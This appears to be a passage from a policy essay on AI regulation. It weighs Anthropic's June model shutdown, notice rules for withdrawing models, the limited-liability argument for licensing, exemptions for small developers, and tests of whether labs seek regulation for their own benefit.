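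It is unclear how many customers the June shutdown drove away. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026, then grew by 47% in the third, which began on the day Fable 5 came back. Lost trust could be one reason for the slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests others, including strong competition from OpenAI, a seasonal dip and the company's rule that it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic introduced that rule to investigate jailbreaks and admits it has "real costs" with customers, so its own safety measures may have caused some of the slowdown.

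A careful customer can keep a second supplier ready, but has to pay to test every important task on both models. The law could reduce that burden by requiring notice, as it does of utilities. Unless the threat was acute, officials would have to give existing customers a few weeks to move and let the lab keep an older model running for them. These rules would have somewhat helped Legion LegalTech, which had built its legal software around Fable 5. They would also leave a faulty model in use for longer, so the exception for acute threats would matter a great deal.

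### Public risk and small developers

Supporters of licensing reply that the public already bears the risk of private AI. The *Common Dreams* essay bases this on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a lab worth $1.1 trillion releases a model that causes $5 trillion of damage. Even if the courts take everything the company has, the shareholders lose $1.1 trillion and everybody else bears the other $3.9 trillion. A company that considers only its shareholders' losses will therefore take too little care. Compensation also cannot help the people a catastrophe kills.

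That is a good reason for the state to act before a release. It doesn't justify every burden, because a useless review makes nobody safer. The essay says that licensing made medicines, aviation and nuclear power safer, but it doesn't separate the effect of licensing from that of better engineering.

Exemptions can prevent much of the harm to small developers. Few of them train models near the frontier, and the FRONTIER Act already requires less of smaller companies. But an exemption based on revenue would also cover a small company with a very capable model. It would be safer to exempt models that do poorly on a short screening test, whoever made them, and to have the government pay for the full test when a small developer needs one. Stout's bottleneck would then depend mainly on how many testers Congress funds.

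### Do the labs want regulation for their own benefit?

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for mandatory federal rules, and sceptics suspect them of trying to keep competitors out. Altman's offer of shares is open to similar suspicion because, as Chivers notes, it could improve OpenAI's relations with the Trump administration and head off a public backlash.

A company can benefit from a rule and also be right about it, so the fact that a lab would gain proves little. Better evidence would come from the details:

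- whether the lab supports exemptions for smaller rivals, or lobbies against them in private;
- whether it accepts rules that cost it more than its competitors, such as liability for damage or auditors it can't choose;
- whether it keeps asking for the same rules when its own position in the market changes;
- whether it gives up money for the same purpose before any law requires it.

Anthropic does fairly well on the third test. It asked for regulation in June, when it had just released its most capable models, and Amodei called for slower development in September, when the company was struggling against OpenAI. The September appeal alone would look much more like an attempt to hold back a rival.

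Anthropic's record on giving up revenue is mixed. It held back Mythos Preview from general sale and refused the Pentagon's terms. But according to *thezvi*'s reading of the prospectus, it will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Refusing to slow down alone could be a sensible response to a race, since one company stopping achieves little, or it could be a way to call for restraint without losing revenue.

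One figure in Anthropic's prospectus fits either view. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Cutting them off in August was expensive, but Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says they probably included other labs training their own models on Claude's answers, so the move also protected Anthropic's lead.
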